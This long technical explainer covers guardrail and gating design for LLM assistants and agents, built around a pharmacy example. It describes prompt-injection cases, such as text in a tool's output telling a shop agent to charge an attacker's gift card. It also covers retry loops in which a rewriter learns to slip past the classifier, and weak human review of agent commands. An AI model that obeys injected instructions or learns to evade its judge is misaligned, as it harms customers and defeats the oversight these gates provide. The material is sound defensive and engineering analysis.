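Redaction, which `FIX` can perform, is fast and predictable. In an example from Guardrails AI, it replaces a name and an email address with tags, much as AWS's masking does. But it removes only what a program can find, and the deletion can create a new violation. The toolkit's sample filter deletes every occurrence of "damn", so it turns "dadamnmn" into "damn" by removing the middle four letters. `FIX` would return that result, whereas `FIX_REASK` would check it first.

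Of these options, only `NOOP` and `EXCEPTION` work on a streamed reply, according to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*. The toolkit's developers also recommend exceptions for complex applications, because the surrounding program can then choose what to do based on which check failed. The application's developer then has to write the state machine, including its retry limit.

A refusal with fixed text is the easiest response to make safe, because someone can approve the wording in advance. The wording must also be the same whether or not Daniel has an order. Refusing can still do harm, so if a customer writes that she has just taken a double dose and the gate blocks the reply, the fixed text should at least include phone numbers for a pharmacist and an emergency line.

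People may approve doubtful cases without reading them, so sending those cases to a person may be less safe than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding session. At one point, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

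The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and the article gives no false-block rate for the classifier in this experiment. Even so, the result weakens the case for the pharmacy's two-threshold design. The 4% miss rate assumed that the pharmacist caught all 26 leaks in the uncertain band. A pharmacist who caught only 13.6% of them would raise the miss rate to about 26%, far worse than the 10% from a single threshold at 0.5. A trained pharmacist looking for one specific fault would probably do better than the testers, but the pharmacy should measure this by planting known leaks in the queue.

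Claude Code hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By the experiment's figures, the user is a worse reviewer than the automated one, although a user who has just seen three blocks may read the next command more carefully.

### A workflow with one repair

Conductor, an open-source program for running multi-step tasks, includes a complete example of a gate called *LLM with Guardrails*. It first searches the request for card numbers, national ID numbers and common phrases for overriding instructions. A small model then checks whether the policy permits the request, a larger model answers it, and the small model judges the draft. If the draft fails, the small model writes repair instructions, the larger model applies them, and the small model checks the result. A second failure ends the workflow with an error. An ordinary request takes three model calls,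 and a repaired one takes five.

A transition table would expose a weakness in the published definition. The judge returns a field called `compliant`, and the workflow repairs the draft only if the value is "false". If the field is missing, the workflow releases the draft, so this step fails open. The check on the request fails closed, because only an explicit "true" leads to an answer.

The other weakness is that, after a successful repair, the workflow returns the rejected draft in the field `answer` as well as the repaired text in `repairedAnswer`. A developer who displays `answer` would show customers the text that the judge had flagged. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this logic error.

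Conductor's judge reads only the draft and the policy, because a malicious request could contain instructions meant for the judge. This design would work for a ban on legal advice but not for the pharmacy's rule, which needs an exchange classifier.

### Fixed rules that overrule the classifier

Some violations are simple enough for ordinary code to recognize. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from another maker of workflow software, combines a language model with fixed rules for moderating user posts. In its example, the model labels a post containing an email address "safe" because the text seems merely promotional. A fixed rule against contact details changes the label to "block". The record keeps the model's label and reasoning next to the rule's.

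The pharmacy could add a rule that flags any draft containing the first name of a customer other than the verified one. Suppose this rule catches five of the ten leaks that the classifier misses and wrongly flags ten more of the 9,900 harmless replies. The miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the false-block rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. Each override of a "safe" verdict also gives the pharmacy a probable example of a classifier miss. These examples will include only obvious leaks, though, so they can't replace a representative sample for calibration.

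These gains depend on the direction of the override. A rule that can only add blocks can't increase the miss rate, but a rule that can approve replies may increase it. If the pharmacy exempted every reply that begins with the standard text about opening hours, the model could append Daniel's order to that text and escape the check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) states the principle that when one language model improves prompts and another grades the changes, the grader can never override a mechanical rejection. Claude Code follows this principle in part. Its deny rules always apply, and in auto mode it ignores allow rules so broad that they would let any code skip the classifier, but narrower allow rules still work.

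The rewriting model needs to know the fixed rules too. In Wahi's system, the instructions allowed four edits per attempt, but the mechanical check rejected any attempt with more than two, so a model could follow its instructions and still fail.

### How retries change the result

Suppose that half of all drafts violate the policy, the classifier misses 5% of violations and never flags a compliant draft, and each draft is independent of the last. Out of 100 first drafts, the gate releases 50 good ones and 2.5 bad ones and flags 47.5. If the model redrafts those 47.5, the same proportions apply again. With *v* as the share of drafts that violate, the share flagged at each attempt is *q* = *v*(1 − *m*), or 0.475. Allowing *R* retries multiplies both good and bad releases by:

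1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^*R*

| Retries allowed | Good replies released | Bad replies released | Requests refused | Bad share of released replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 73.8% | 3.7% | 22.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 4.3% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| No limit | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |

Retries therefore make the gate more useful without making a released reply less trustworthy, since every step releases 20 good replies for each bad one. However, more bad replies reach customers in total. A pharmacy that considers releasing a bad reply 1,000 times as bad as losing a good one shouldn't answer such requests at all, with or without retries.

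The constant share depends on the drafts being independent. Suppose half of the requests always lead to violating drafts and the other half never do. First drafts still give 50% good releases and 2.5% bad ones, but the gate now retries only requests that always lead to violating drafts. After three retries, good releases are still at 50%, and bad ones have risen to 50% × (1 − 0.95⁴), or 9.3%.

The gate's log can show which of the two situations applies. Second drafts pass the classifier 52.5% of the time when drafts are independent, the same rate as first drafts, but only 5% of the time when requests are hopeless, and then every one that passes is a violation. A low pass rate for second drafts is therefore a reason to refuse sooner.

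### When the rewriter learns from rejections

A rewriter that receives the reason for a rejection can learn what the policy requires, which lowers *v*, but it can also learn what the classifier misses, which raises *m*. The table compares these effects after three retries. In one case, the reason cuts violations to 10% of rewrites. In the other, violations remain at 50%, but the miss rate rises to 20%, 40% and 60% on successive rewrites.

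| Case | Good replies released | Bad replies released | Bad share of released replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts are independent | 90.4% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Half of the requests are hopeless | 50.0% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| The rewriter learns the policy | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| The rewriter learns to pass the classifier | 86.1% | 12.8% | 12.9% |

Evidence for the benefit comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*. Their guard, Tri-Guard, reviews an agent's plan before each action and chooses to proceed, refuse or update. "Update" sends the agent an explanation of what is wrong and asks for a new plan, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the attempts run out, the action doesn't take place. The tests gave agents legitimate tasks with an attacker's instruction hidden in the request or in a tool's response. These are averages over four agents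 and both hiding places:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| TS-Guard, an existing guard with only safe and unsafe verdicts, in the same loop | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% |

Tri-Guard let slightly more attacks through but saved over four times as many tasks. Anna's draft also mixes a sentence she needs with one she mustn't see, so the pharmacy could expect the same kind of gain from rewriting. The explanations may not account for all of Tri-Guard's gain, because Sun and colleagues trained it on tasks of this mixed type.

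The opposite effect is harder to measure. In Wahi's system, the model that proposes changes retains the grader's objections for up to three attempts. A proposal that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at satisfying the grader. Wahi thinks capping retries mitigates this problem but does not solve it. Conductor's developers allow only one repair for the same reason, warning that an unlimited loop eventually produces text that merely evades the judge.

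The pharmacy can reduce the risk by giving the rewriter a policy-based reason, such as "the second sentence names another customer's medicine", and withholding the classifier's score. Staff can also read samples of replies released on the first, second and third attempts. If the share of replies containing leaks rises with each attempt, the rewriter is probably learning to pass the classifier.

### Claude Fable 5's switch to another model

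A fallback sends the request to a different model instead of asking the first one for another draft. It makes sense when the danger depends on how capable the model is. A weaker model writes worse software exploits, but it would reveal Daniel's insulin just as clearly, so a fallback wouldn't help the pharmacy.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain the switch from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 for developers at the model's launch. For streamed replies, their rules amount to the following machine:

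| Current state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no text sent | Classifier blocks | Run the same request on Opus 4.8; go to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, no text sent | Text starts | Stream it; go to Fable 5, mid-reply |
| Fable 5, mid-reply | Classifier blocks | Keep the text already sent and have Opus 4.8 continue it; go to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, mid-reply | Reply ends | Start the next turn with Fable 5 |
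| Opus 4.8 | Reply ends | Start the next turn with Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 refuses too | Return a refusal; go to Refused |
| Either Fable 5 state | Classifier blocks, but Opus 4.8 is overloaded or at its usage limit | Return a refusal that names a model to retry; go to Refused |

The table applies only to requests that include fallback settings. Later turns stay on Opus 4.8 because the flagged text remains in the conversation, and Fable 5's classifier would probably block it again. The drawback is that the weaker model also answers harmless follow-up questions.

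When a reply is streamed, a block partway through leaves the user with text from a flagged exchange, and Opus 4.8 builds on it. The pharmacy's gate avoids this by holding text back. Without streaming, the service drops Fable 5's partial text and Opus 4.8 answers without it. The text left in the conversation after a block can therefore depend on a display setting.

Anthropic had changed several of these transitions by November 2026. At launch, the service retried every blocked request on Opus 4.8. A developer can now name up to three fallback models or let the service choose one by the type of violation. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning have no recommended fallback, so by default the refusal stands. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests in the company's own apps go to the newer Opus 5, while requests about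 offensive computer security still go to Opus 4.8. The apps notify users of each switch. If users turn switching off, a block pauses the conversation.

In mid-June, Anthropic applied the rule about later turns only to replies without streaming, but it now covers streamed replies too. The service doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule and may try Fable 5 again at any time, so a developer testing the system can't assume that the same conversation always follows the same path.

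At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output. It now charges for them in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, the categories where it measures few false positives. Anthropic intends the charge to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since attackers who need many tries must pay for the failed ones.

### Correcting an agent's action instead of blocking it

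For a chat assistant, sending a refusal is nearly always possible. An agent that steers a car can't simply stop responding in front of an obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore built a predictive guardrail, which estimates where an action will lead and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. They define a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative once the failure has happened. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent will encounter if it does its best from then on:

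*V* = max over strategies of (min over time of ℓ)

If *V* is negative, even the best strategy ends in failure. The guardrail allows an action if the predicted margin stays positive afterwards and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest predicted margin. Pandya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on simulated outcomes to estimate these values from text descriptions.

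Their shopping test shows why looking ahead matters. An agent has a cart worth $469.89, a budget of $50, and time to remove five of the seven items. Each removal lowers the total, so checking actions one at a time finds nothing wrong. The unguarded agent removed the wrong items and checked out at $118.98, while the guardrail got the total down to $40.94. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same unguarded agent. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, also succeeded with seven, and eight carts are too few to show much.

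In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues compared the predictive guardrail with flag-and-block by training a second model of the same size to flag dangerous steering. This classifier had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised a flag. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a separately trained recovery driver didn't help much, because the classifier had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it raised a flag it was often too late to steer away. The predictive guardrail had the highest success rate with all three driving agents, because it was trained on detection and recovery together. However, it needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, which many agents' tasks lack.

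Guards that ask a general language model to predict consequences have a less consistent record. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks. A second model predicted the consequences of each proposed action, and a gate sent risky actions back for revision. The table shows the results without and with the gate:

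| Agent | Office work: safety score | Office work: completion score | Household: tasks confirmed safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate improved safety for all four agents in office work but for only one in the household. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens in office work and 3.2 times as many in the household. When agents could consult the predictions but no gate enforced them, safety in office work fell for two of the four.

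Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. When they replaced the real feedback with irrelevant text, the Qwen agent's safety score in office work rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, the highest of any version they tested on that agent, but the completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so both scores are needed to judge whether a correction worked.

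## Proving that the gate does what its design says

According to its transition table, the pharmacy gate sends a reply only after a "safe" verdict. An engineer could test this with a few thousand conversations, but some combinations of flags, rewrites and timeouts are so rare that they might not come up. A model checker covers them all by starting in the gate's first state, applying every event to every state it reaches, and testing a stated condition in each one. With eight states and five events, the pharmacy gate has only 40 cases to check.

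### Every state the gate can reach

The checking program assumes that the classifier can return any verdict at any time, including a late one or one that contradicts the last, and doesn't run the classifier itself. A condition proved under this assumption holds with any classifier, however bad.

| Number of events | States reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | Generating |
| 1 | Checking with no rewrites so far; Refused |
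| 2 | Sent; first Rewriting |
| 3 | Checking with one rewrite so far |
| 4 | Second Rewriting |
| 5 | Checking with two rewrites so far |
| 6 | None |

The sixth event leads to no new state, so the search is complete. Conversations in Watched start with the rewrite count at two, and a second search from there confirms that they never reach Rewriting.

The pharmacy mainly requires that the gate send only text that the classifier has passed in exactly that form. The checker can't store every possible reply, but it needs only one yes/no value, which records whether the current text has a "safe" verdict. The value becomes "no" when a new draft or rewrite is ready, and "yes" when a "safe" verdict arrives with that draft's number. The checker must prove that the value is "yes" whenever the gate is in Sent. A condition like this, which must hold in every reachable state, is called an invariant.

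The proof is a short induction. The invariant holds at the start because the gate begins in Generating. Only three cells lead to Sent, one for each copy of Checking, and all three require a "safe" verdict on the current draft. Once in Sent, the gate ignores every event, so the invariant still holds. Without the draft numbers, the checker would find a violation after four events, when a late "safe" verdict on the first draft makes the gate send the rewrite.

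The pharmacy also needs the rewriting to stop eventually. To prove that it does, the engineer gives Generating the rank 6, the alternating Checking and Rewriting states the ranks 5 to 1, and Sent and Refused the rank 0. Every event that the gate doesn't ignore lowers the rank, so a reply involves at most six such events. A timeout leads to Refused from every unfinished state. The limit is 10 seconds per state, so Anna gets a reply or a refusal within a minute. This assumes that ignored events don't restart the clock. If they did, a stream of stale verdicts could keep Anna waiting forever.

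Finally, every state must handle every event. Of the 40 cells, 18 change the state and 22 deliberately ignore the event. A simple program should confirm that no cell is empty, because software with a missing case may do something nobody intended. The list of events must also be complete. For example, Conductor's judge can leave out its `compliant` field, and a reply without a verdict doesn't match any of the pharmacy's five events. The pharmacy's software should therefore treat any classifier output it can't read as a timeout.

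### Planting faults

A checker that reports no violations may simply have a bug. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore pairs each invariant with deliberately broken models that the checker has to reject. The pharmacy can do the same by changing one cell, so that a timeout after two rewrites leads to Sent. The checker then returns a shortest path to a violation:

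| Step | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text ready | Checking, no rewrites so far |
| 2 | Violating | Rewriting |
| 3 | Text ready | Checking, one rewrite so far |
| 4 | Violating | Rewriting |
| 5 | Text ready | Checking, two rewrites so far |
| 6 | Timeout | Sent |

The gate has now sent a text that never received a verdict. Ordinary testing would rarely find this fault. The pharmacy's classifier flags 2.88% of drafts, and if it also flags half of the first rewrites and times out in 0.5% of checks, the fault occurs about once in 14,000 replies. In a Watched conversation, the fault requires only a draft and a timeout, so customers who have already triggered a flag are the most likely to receive unchecked text.

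The table also misses a fault because it combines the verdict and the sending into one step. In the real software, another program might change the text between the two, perhaps by adding a summary of all orders under the name Lind. The pharmacy would then leak Daniel's order even though the table passed every check. To expose the fault, the model needs an extra state, Approved, between Checking and Sent, and two extra events, "text changed" and "delivered". The checker then finds the fault through a path of four events: text ready, safe, text changed, delivered.

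The remedy is to tie the approval to the text. When the classifier passes a draft, the gate stores the draft's hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if the text does. The program that sends the reply recalculates the hash and rejects any text that doesn't match. Soni's runtime for agents works similarly. The software that carries out actions accepts only a signed, single-use token for one specific action, which the gate issues only after an "allow" verdict.

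Soni checked three invariants of that runtime: no action happens without a matching token, no token works twice, and no agent acts after a supervisor has stopped it. All three hold in each of the model's 291 reachable states. The checker also found violations in the three broken models, where the shortest paths to a violation were four, five and eight steps. But the model covers only a small version of the system, so the search can't find a fault that needs more parts than the model contains.

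Running code can also diverge from the model. Soni replays recorded runs through the model and blocks a release if the model rejects any of them. In tests, the model accepted a million legal sequences and rejected a handmade bypass, but the legal sequences were synthetic, which makes them a weaker test than records of real use.

### What a proof about the gate leaves open

The invariant guarantees that the classifier checked every text the gate released, but the classifier may have been wrong. If the pharmacy replaced its classifier with a program that always returns "safe", the gate would send Daniel's insulin order to Anna, and every proof would still hold. The proofs also don't cover messages that never reach the gate.

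*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) explicitly separates the control logic from the classifiers' accuracy. One rule in the design is that no classifier can cause the release of information about a user to outsiders without valid authorization and human approval. Eslamimehr checks this rule on a model of the control logic using PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The theory takes the classifiers' miss rates as measured inputs, which no proof about the control logic can improve.

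Classifier miss rates can be multiplied together only if the classifiers' errors are independent. Suppose a leak escapes only if two classifiers both miss it, and each misses 10% of leaks. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. Without that assumption, the only guarantee is that both miss at most 10%. If a shared weakness, such as common training data, may defeat both on 3% of leaks and their errors are otherwise independent, the bound is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%. Adding more classifiers with the same weakness can't bring the bound below 3%.

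*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses an induction much like the pharmacy's to prove that an agent never reaches an unsafe state. At each step, the guardrail either blocks the action, which leaves the state unchanged, or first proves that the next state is safe. The proof assumes that software has correctly translated natural language into formal terms. For the pharmacy, this would mean assuming that the classifier's verdicts are correct.

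Model checking also becomes impractical as a gate grows. Each additional yes/no value can double the number of states, so 20 of them could turn the pharmacy's eight states into more than eight million. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies this growth as a common limitation of the method, and adds that analysis before deployment can't verify plans an agent makes while running. A gate largely avoids this second problem because its table is fixed in advance, and the checker can treat the agent, like the classifier, as a source of arbitrary events.

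Some gates cannot be proved correct because their task is impossible. For example, a gate for a programming agent might try to decide whether code is dangerous before it runs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program in a class defined by behavior and let all others through, unless the class is trivial. Such a gate must therefore miss some dangerous programs, block some harmless ones, or both.

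### LeanGuard's proofs about tool calls

A proof about a gate's decisions is useful only if the gate bases those decisions on accurate information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs against formal policies and found that what the record contained mattered as much as how expressive the policy language was. Attackers can write into parts of that record. The guardrail system in *LEANGUARD* (November 2026) is designed to keep text written by attackers from influencing its decisions.

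In its main example, a shop's agent is handling an exchange. Text planted in a tool's output instructs the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The agent proposes that call, and LeanGuard processes it as follows:

1. **Evidence.** The software around the agent intercepts the call and treats it as untrusted. A component called an adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts that the policy needs. A note claiming that the customer has agreed doesn't count as evidence.
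2. **Policy.** LeanGuard tests the call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. At least one rule must permit the call, every applicable requirement must hold, no prohibition may apply, and the evaluation must finish without errors.
3. **Denial.** The customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the gift card isn't on the account, so LeanGuard denies the call. It can tell the agent which rules failed and suggest asking the customer. Once the customer confirms, the agent can propose the exchange again.

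The rules can refer to past actions, for example by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it. Missing data always leads to a denial. Otherwise, a rule such as "the order has not shipped" could be true merely because the shipping status was missing. The customer's confirmation covers one exact action and works once, so an agent can't obtain approval for one payment and then change the amount. LeanGuard also records an approved call before carrying it out, which prevents a second attempt while the result of the first is unknown.

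The central theorem is that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy as interpreted in a separately defined temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The proof covers every policy and every possible history. Lean checks it once, when the developer builds the policy, so the gate doesn't construct a proof for each call. The theorem protects the shop only if the adapter reports the database correctly, every consequential call passes through LeanGuard, and the Lean rules express what the shop wants.

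LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models on two benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service in retail, airlines and telecom, and DTap attacks agents with malicious instructions, given either directly or through material the agents read.

| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
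| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The count of zero forbidden calls on τ²-bench is almost guaranteed, because the guard and the count use the same Lean policy. A language model judge that compared the agents' actions with the benchmark's written rules still flagged 6.5% of guarded conversations, down from 9.7% without a guard. The theorem doesn't cover any of the errors behind these flags. Some were the judge's mistakes. Others came from written rules that the Lean policy left out, or from another model that stood in for a real confirmation screen and falsely recorded customer consent.

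Agents completed fewer harmless tasks on DTap with LeanGuard largely because the test only permitted them to read data, so LeanGuard also blocked legitimate changes. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

LeanGuard can also search for a similar call that the policy allows. For example, if an agent proposes to spend 70 units when only 40 remain in the budget, and the task permits a smaller amount, the search can reduce the amount to 40 and prove that the new call complies. The search has so far run only on recorded denials. It found a proven repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method.

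LeanGuard checks tool calls but not the text of replies. In customer service and travel, attacks that caused harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. The pharmacy could therefore use LeanGuard for its rule about opening records but not for its rule about health data in replies.

### Verifying a classifier's last layer

Proofs about a gate don't cover the classifier, so some researchers have tried to verify that too. Existing methods for proving properties of neural networks either take too long on language models or give bounds that become useless as errors build up from layer to layer. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore verify only the classifier's last layer.

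The earlier layers of such a classifier turn a text into a list of numbers *x*, called its representation. Like Anthropic's probe, the last layer computes a weighted sum *z*, which the sigmoid function converts into a score:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*, score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Kezins and colleagues computed the representations of 10,000 toxic texts, drew a box around them, rotated to fit closely, and checked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. The sigmoid always gives a higher score for a higher *z*, so the point with the lowest *z* also has the lowest score. That point is the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is as low as possible and each coordinate with a negative weight is as high as possible. If this corner scores above the threshold, every other point in the box does too.

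Suppose a representation has two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = 0. In a box where *x*₁ runs from 1 to 3 and *x*₂ from 0 to 1, the lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1). There *z* is 1 and the score is 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 catches everything in the box. Now suppose another toxic text has the representation (3, 4). The classifier catches it with a score of 0.88, but the box has to extend to *x*₂ = 4 to include it. The lowest-scoring corner is now (1, 4), where the score is 0.12. The box therefore contains points that the classifier misses, although it catches every text used to draw the box.

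Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three had holes, both with one large box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of texts. The Llama classifier had holes even though it had caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test.

For the single box, scoring the 10,000 texts would have led to the same result without any geometry. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box drawn around a text that the classifier misses must contain a hole at that text's representation.

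A second method replaces the boxes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the toxic representations and calculates how much of their probability lies above the threshold. The table compares this share with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The lower threshold is the highest one that catches all 100 toxic texts. For Llama, it equals the balanced threshold.

| Classifier | Toxic texts caught, balanced threshold | Share of cloud above it | Share of cloud above lower threshold | Harmless texts flagged, lower threshold |
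|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

BERT rises to 100%, but the last column shows that it also flags 59% of harmless texts, which makes it useless for most products. The best classifier by these shares is also not the best one on the test. One likely reason is that the clouds fit the data imperfectly, especially for Llama, whose representations were too large for the method to model how their numbers vary together.

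### From representations back to texts

Customers send text, so a certificate about representations helps the pharmacy only if it implies something about texts. When a certificate succeeds, every point in a box of representations scores above the threshold, so the classifier flags every text whose representation falls inside that box, including texts nobody has written yet.

However, those texts may not be the ones the box was meant to capture. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this problem the embedding gap. In its example, a verified region surrounds questions about whether the user is talking to a human or a robot, but the network may also place an unrelated sentence there. The certificate then guarantees a wrong answer for that sentence. Harmful texts can also fall outside every box. The single box for Llama captured only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held out. If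 the pharmacy drew a box around known leaks, "Daniel's apples arrive on Thursday" might fall outside it, near messages about grocery deliveries, and the certificate would not cover it.

A hole is even harder to interpret. In the two-number example, the corner (1, 4) may not represent any text, or it may represent a harmless text that the classifier is right to pass. We can't find out by translating the point back into words, because the network can't run in reverse. A hole therefore shows that the proof failed, but not that the classifier gives any actual text too low a score.

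### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

Model checking can also estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first known as Pro2Guard, does. For a household robot, an expert chooses a few yes/no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%.

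These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The PRISM model checker calculates the chance that the robot never reaches an unsafe state from its current position. If that chance falls below a threshold, say 0.9, the system intervenes.

For the pharmacy, suppose that once another customer's record is open, each turn has a 2% chance of a leak and a 50% chance of ending the conversation safely. Otherwise the conversation continues with the record still open. The chance *p* of an eventual leak satisfies:

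*p* = 0.02 + 0.48*p*

This gives *p* = 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%. A gate that requires at least a 97% chance of staying safe would intervene as soon as the record opens, before the assistant has written anything about it.

In household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. The agent can ignore a warning, so this mode is only advisory. The system acts as a gate when it halts the agent instead. Halting reduced unsafe behavior by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. In simulated driving, the system warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at its most lenient threshold, though in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation.

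With enough recorded runs, the method guarantees that its estimate is probably close to the true value. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues deliberately used only 30 runs per driving scenario, far fewer than the guarantee requires, so their results show that the warnings can be useful but don't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. The estimates are also reliable only if future behavior resembles the recorded runs. The pharmacy's 3.8% might be accurate for ordinary customers but far too low for someone who has spent ten turns trying to learn about Daniel.

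### Gates that classify and gates that verify

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that safety gates should verify instead of classify. The gates in that paper accept or reject changes that an AI system repeatedly proposes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. They don't check the system's replies.

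Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step *n*, and *T*ₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to stay finite, which limits the total risk over an endless run. The sum of all *T*ₙ must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the gate examines, every classifier obeys a limit of this form, with a constant *C* and an exponent β below 1:

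*T*ₙ ≤ *C* δₙ^β

If δₙ falls as 1/*n*² and β is 0.75, then *T*ₙ is at most *C*/*n*^1.5, and the sum of all the *T*ₙ is at most about 2.6*C*. The gate becomes strict so quickly that it eventually accepts almost nothing. The theorem covers risks that fall at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* > 1, but some slower schedules can satisfy both requirements.

Scrivens's alternative starts from one set of parameters already known to be safe. For a robot controller, let *m* be the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle, and let *L* be an upper bound on how far the path shifts per unit of change in the parameters. The gate only has to measure whether a change is smaller than *m*/*L*. Any such change shifts the path by less than *m*, so the robot can't hit anything in the scenarios that the check covers.

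A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested both approaches on a controller with 240 parameters. All 18 classifier setups failed the two requirements, while the distance check accepted 500 of 500 changes without an error. But the classifiers were tested on changes about 30 times as large, typically 21 times the radius within which the distance check accepts anything. At that size, the distance check accepted none. The 500 changes in its own test were all safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored the same.

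Other results show that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of *L* and on the test that declares the distance check's starting point safe. In an experiment with a robot arm and added obstacles, *L* was an estimate, and one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes. When Scrivens applied the method to a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, a safety test with 10 prompts rejected none of 42 versions, while a test with 50 prompts rejected 20 of 49.

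The theorem doesn't carry over directly to the pharmacy. Scrivens limits the formal results to gates on parameter changes and excludes discrete sets of possible changes, such as sets of texts. The distance check has no obvious counterpart for replies, because similar wording doesn't guarantee similar safety. For example, "Your insulin arrives on Thursday" and "Daniel's insulin arrives on Thursday" differ by only one word.

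## Measuring which outputs and actions reach the gate

A proof about the pharmacy gate's table does not rule out mistakes in the software built from it or messages that bypass the gate, so engineers measure both risks. They call both measures "coverage". Here, "test coverage" means the share of the gate's states and transitions that a set of tests exercises, and "coverage" alone still means the share of real outputs that pass through the gate. The pharmacy could reach 100% test coverage even if every text message bypassed the gate.

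### A test list for the pharmacy gate

ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, defines three levels of test coverage for state machines:

| Level | What the tests exercise | Pharmacy gate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | Every state | 8 states | 2 |
| Valid transitions | Every cell that changes the state | 18 cells | 11 |
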